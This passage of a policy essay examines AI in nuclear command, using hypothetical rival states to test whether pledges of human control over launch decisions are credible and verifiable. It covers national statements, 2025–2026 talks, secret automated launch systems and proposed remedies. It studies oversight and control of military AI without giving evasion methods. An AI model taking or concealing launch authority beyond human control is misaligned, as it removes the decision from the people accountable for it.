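The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggests that AI could also challenge leaders' assumptions or make groupthink worse. There is some evidence that its advice can correct mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn examined answer changes that followed the AI's advice among respondents who had done badly in the practice rounds. Only about half of these changes were corrections among respondents who knew least about AI, compared with nearly 70% among those who knew most.

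Corva could have one model write the briefing and another look for reasons the alarm might be false, which Petrov had to do himself. The second model would need different data or different training, or it might repeat the first one's mistake. It would also have to be selective, because officers would soon ignore a model that objected to every alarm. Corva could use past false alarms to test whether the model objects when it should, but it could not test whether the model would wrongly object during a real attack.

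## Can states credibly promise to keep humans in control?

Meren may fear that software will start a war by mistake even if Corva has never threatened it with an automatic launch. Corva's president could try to calm Meren by promising that a person will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But this promise is at least as hard to check as a threat of automatic launch, because Corva would have to show that none of its command centres has a launch computer and that nobody will install one later.

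The promise is also easy to reverse. The Soviet Perimeter system stayed semi-dormant until a senior official switched it on, so a similar system without a human crew in the bunker could pass an inspection when there was no crisis.

In a crisis, Corva would be most tempted to break its promise to keep humans in control. Suppose a secret automatic launch system is worth 1 to Corva in peacetime, as insurance against an attack that kills its leaders. Meren has a 10% chance of discovering the system, and the penalty would be 20 in sanctions and lost trust. The expected penalty is therefore 2, which is enough to make Corva keep its promise. In a crisis, such an attack becomes ten times as likely, so the system is worth 10 and Corva builds it despite the same expected penalty. To prevent this, Meren would need a 50% chance of discovering the system, but Corva would probably be sending foreign inspectors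 home during a crisis.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a different promise with similar weaknesses, an American pledge not to use a large lead in AI to threaten other countries' survival. They point out that a penalty may look heavy today but light beside what a government could gain later, and that new leaders may have different intentions. They also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. One alternative, which they call a foreclosure guarantee, is to make the forbidden act very difficult. Corva could, for instance, fit its silos with switches that two officers must turn by hand and that aren't wired to any computer. To connect a computer later, Corva would have to refit every silo, which would take months, and Meren might notice. Patell and Guest argue that making an adversary somewhat more confident could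 be enough to stop it from attacking first, so Meren wouldn't need to be certain.

### Who has promised what

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said publicly that people will control nuclear weapons or decisions about them. The quotations in the table come from the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

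| Who and when | What people are to control | Does this include warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Not mentioned |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, if critical |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
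| US Congress, defence act for fiscal year 2025 | "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions | No |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgement to play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| United States, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes |

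Pakistan says it supports the principle and wants every nuclear state to endorse it. It also endorsed the *Blueprint for Action*, a 2024 summit document that repeats the broad wording of August 2022. Only the US Congress has put its statement into national law. But the law's sentence on human action is a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise" the requirement for such action, and a later Congress could repeal it.

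Sources disagree about whether Russia has made such a pledge. Schwartz and Horowitz write that it has not, while Jensen and colleagues include it among the seven states that have done so "in some form". Jensen and colleagues rely on the Arms Control Association's fact sheet, so the Russian texts quoted there should settle the matter. In December 2024 Russia called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint", without singling out nuclear weapons. In its report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Russia wrote that it "ensures, on an ongoing basis" that human judgement is decisive in the nuclear field.

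Russia's public statement about human control of nuclear weapons describes what Russia says it already does. It doesn't promise that a person will approve every launch, a promise the American text more or less makes. Jensen and colleagues are right if a pledge is defined loosely, and Schwartz and Horowitz are right if it is defined strictly. Timing may also explain some of the disagreement, since the clearest Russian text dates only from 2026.

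### Everything before the decision

Suppose a state promises human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", the wording Joe Biden and Xi Jinping used in November 2024. It would keep that promise even if software identified the attack, wrote the briefing and narrowed the options to two, as long as the president chose between them.

The August 2022 wording is much broader, because identifying an attack is surely critical to informing a decision. But each government decides for itself which actions are critical. "Involvement" is also a weak requirement, since an officer who looks at the software's briefing for ten seconds and presses "approve" has been involved.

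The American text of May 2026 may be weaker than it looks. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration added "in all cases" but left out "all actions critical to". Read literally, the newer version might require only one person somewhere in the process of informing the president, whereas the older one required a person at each critical step. The change could just be one of drafting style, and the Trump administration presented the policy as unchanged.

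Russia opposes using "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the term has no clear definition in international law. The objection suits a government that wants few limits, but SIPRI also found that the terms are unclear. A more useful promise would describe what a person has to do. For example, it could require duty officers to record their own reading of the sensors before seeing the software's, and Corva's auditors could then check the records.

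### The talks in late 2026

Nuclear states have been reluctant to let anyone else hold them to promises to keep humans in control. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23). The resolution demands human control over nuclear command systems. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice, and to tell other countries voluntarily how they are doing so.

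The Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, which is probably the later vote of the full Assembly. The United States and Russia voted against the text, and RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* (2026) reports that every other nuclear state opposed it or abstained.

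A state may have reasons to vote against a demand for something it has already promised. The American delegation said that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to centralised global control of a critical technology. Another likely reason is that when a government publishes its procedures, others can check whether it follows them. The resolution put the subject on the provisional agenda for the Assembly's next annual session, which opened in September 2026.

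That month Kimball urged Donald Trump and Xi to use their Washington summit to start talks on rules for AI in nuclear systems. At the summit Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But they agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

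Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November, after the trip, that they had agreed humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He said that superintelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Neither government has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

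The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the one Biden reached with Xi because it includes conventional operations, but it is also vaguer. Bessent spoke of humans being "involved" in military decisions, which is less than controlling them, and nobody has defined "major". A false alarm isn't a military action, so the understanding would allow fully automated warning. A fixed-rule computer that counts nuclear explosions, like Kahn's, isn't superintelligence by any normal definition, whereas resolution 80/23 applies to nuclear command systems with or without AI.

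Talks on conventional weapons have moved slowly too. In November, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to develop rules for autonomous weapons by 2028. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the agreement and left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The UN had launched a separate initiative on military AI in October, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

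### What could make the promise hold?

In the numerical example, Corva breaks its promise because the system is worth 10 in a crisis and the expected penalty is only 2. A ban, or penalties for building such a system, would raise the expected penalty, while longer decision times and forces that can survive an attack would lower the system's value in a crisis. Hotlines and testing standards would change neither number much, but they could limit the damage from whatever AI the promise still allows. Meren could also check some of these remedies more fully than others.

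| Remedy | What Meren could check | What Corva could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Binding ban | Corva's signature, its laws and perhaps some of its hardware | Software in its command centres |
| Penalties for automated launch | Any public claim to have automated | A secret system |
| Incident notices and hotlines | Whether Corva called, and whether its account fits Meren's own data | Who or what really caused the incident |
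| Testing standards | Published methods, perhaps a demonstration | Test results, and which software is in use |
| Longer decision times | Warheads in storage away from their missiles | Orders to launch on warning |
| Survivable forces | Submarines under construction or leaving port | Where they go and what orders they carry |

Kimball wants a binding agreement, along with regular reports on AI in nuclear operations and independent audits. Lin (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons*, stresses how hard it would be to verify limits on AI and gives more weight to limits that states impose on themselves. A treaty without inspections can fail badly, as it did when the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and ran a huge secret weapons programme anyway. The United States and Russia also no longer have an inspection system that could check limits on AI,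 because New START, the last treaty limiting their strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. Still, a ban would give an engineer in Corva a legal reason to refuse to build the system or to tell somebody about it, which would make discovery more likely.

A rule against putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft and submarines would probably be the easiest part of a ban to verify, because a cockpit is easier to see than code. The United States decided to have a crew on board its new B-21 bomber, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* quotes the general in charge of the bomber force in 2016 as saying "I like the man in the loop". But Russia is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, and would have to give it up to accept such a rule. Checking that bombers have crews also wouldn't show whether humans control missile launches.

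A government that automates to threaten others has to tell them about it, so other states could penalize the announcement with sanctions without finding out whether the system was real. That would also discourage bluffing. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and penalties would do nothing about a system like that unless somebody discovered it.

Horowitz's essay on strategic stability proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the American and Soviet navies used to manage dangerous encounters. Under it, states would share information about military systems that rely on machine learning. If one of Corva's drones then killed three sailors from Meren, officers who already knew each other could discuss it within the hour. Their conversation would be more useful if Corva had explained years earlier which of its drones can fire without approval,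 because Meren could compare that explanation with Corva's account of the incident. The essay also suggests agreements on human involvement in early warning, which most of the pledges leave out.

At its roundtable, the Federation of American Scientists heard proposals for a testing regime specifically for nuclear-related AI. The tests would cover ordinary reliability, deliberate attacks on the software, and how well people and software work together. Corva would benefit from such tests even if Meren never believed the results, but they could also make officers trust the software too much, as the West Point results suggest. Participants doubted that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would suit AI. One obvious difficulty is that inspectors can weigh uranium, but Corva could copy a model to another computer in minutes.

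Some participants wanted AI companies to refuse to let their systems hold launch authority. That would help with language models, because few organisations can build the most advanced ones, but it wouldn't stop Corva's own engineers from writing a fixed rule.

Longer decision times would directly reduce the appeal of automation. If Corva stored its warheads apart from its missiles, a computer couldn't launch anything until crews had joined them. But if Corva and a rival both started reassembling their missiles during a crisis, whoever finished first might be tempted to attack. Separate storage would therefore work best for a state that keeps some other force safe at sea.

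Survivable forces do the most to make the promise believable. If submarines would carry out most of Corva's retaliation anyway, the secret system might be worth only 1 even in a crisis, and an expected penalty of 2 would be enough to deter cheating. Meren wouldn't have to inspect any software, because it could see that Corva had little to gain from cheating. But submarines are expensive, and a rival might not want Corva to have them. Better sensors and software could also make them easier to find, which would make the promise less reliable.

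### What would a promise give up?

A believable promise of human control could weaken deterrence. In the port example, Meren stayed away if it saw even slightly more than a 5% chance that Corva's machine was real. Meren might suspect that a machine existed even if Corva had never mentioned one. If the president convincingly rules one out, that suspicion disappears and Meren may bomb the port.

The usual reply, that a state with survivable forces doesn't need automation, is persuasive for retaliation after a nuclear attack. But those forces don't protect the port, because having submarines doesn't make the president any more willing to start a nuclear war over it. A better argument against automating that threat is that even very rare false launches would cancel out the machine's small benefit. Corva could spend the money on defending the port instead.

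Human control also rules out less than it seems to. For instance, it still allows predelegation, because a person would make the decision. The promise weakens deterrence only to the extent that Meren believes it. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that Corva is lying, some of Meren's fear will remain, and so will some of the danger that Meren will overreact.

The objection is strongest for North Korea, which seems the state most likely to automate and has not promised to keep humans in control. South Korea could give the North less reason to automate by dropping its plans to strike the North's leadership early in a war, but those plans are part of how South Korea tries to deter an attack.
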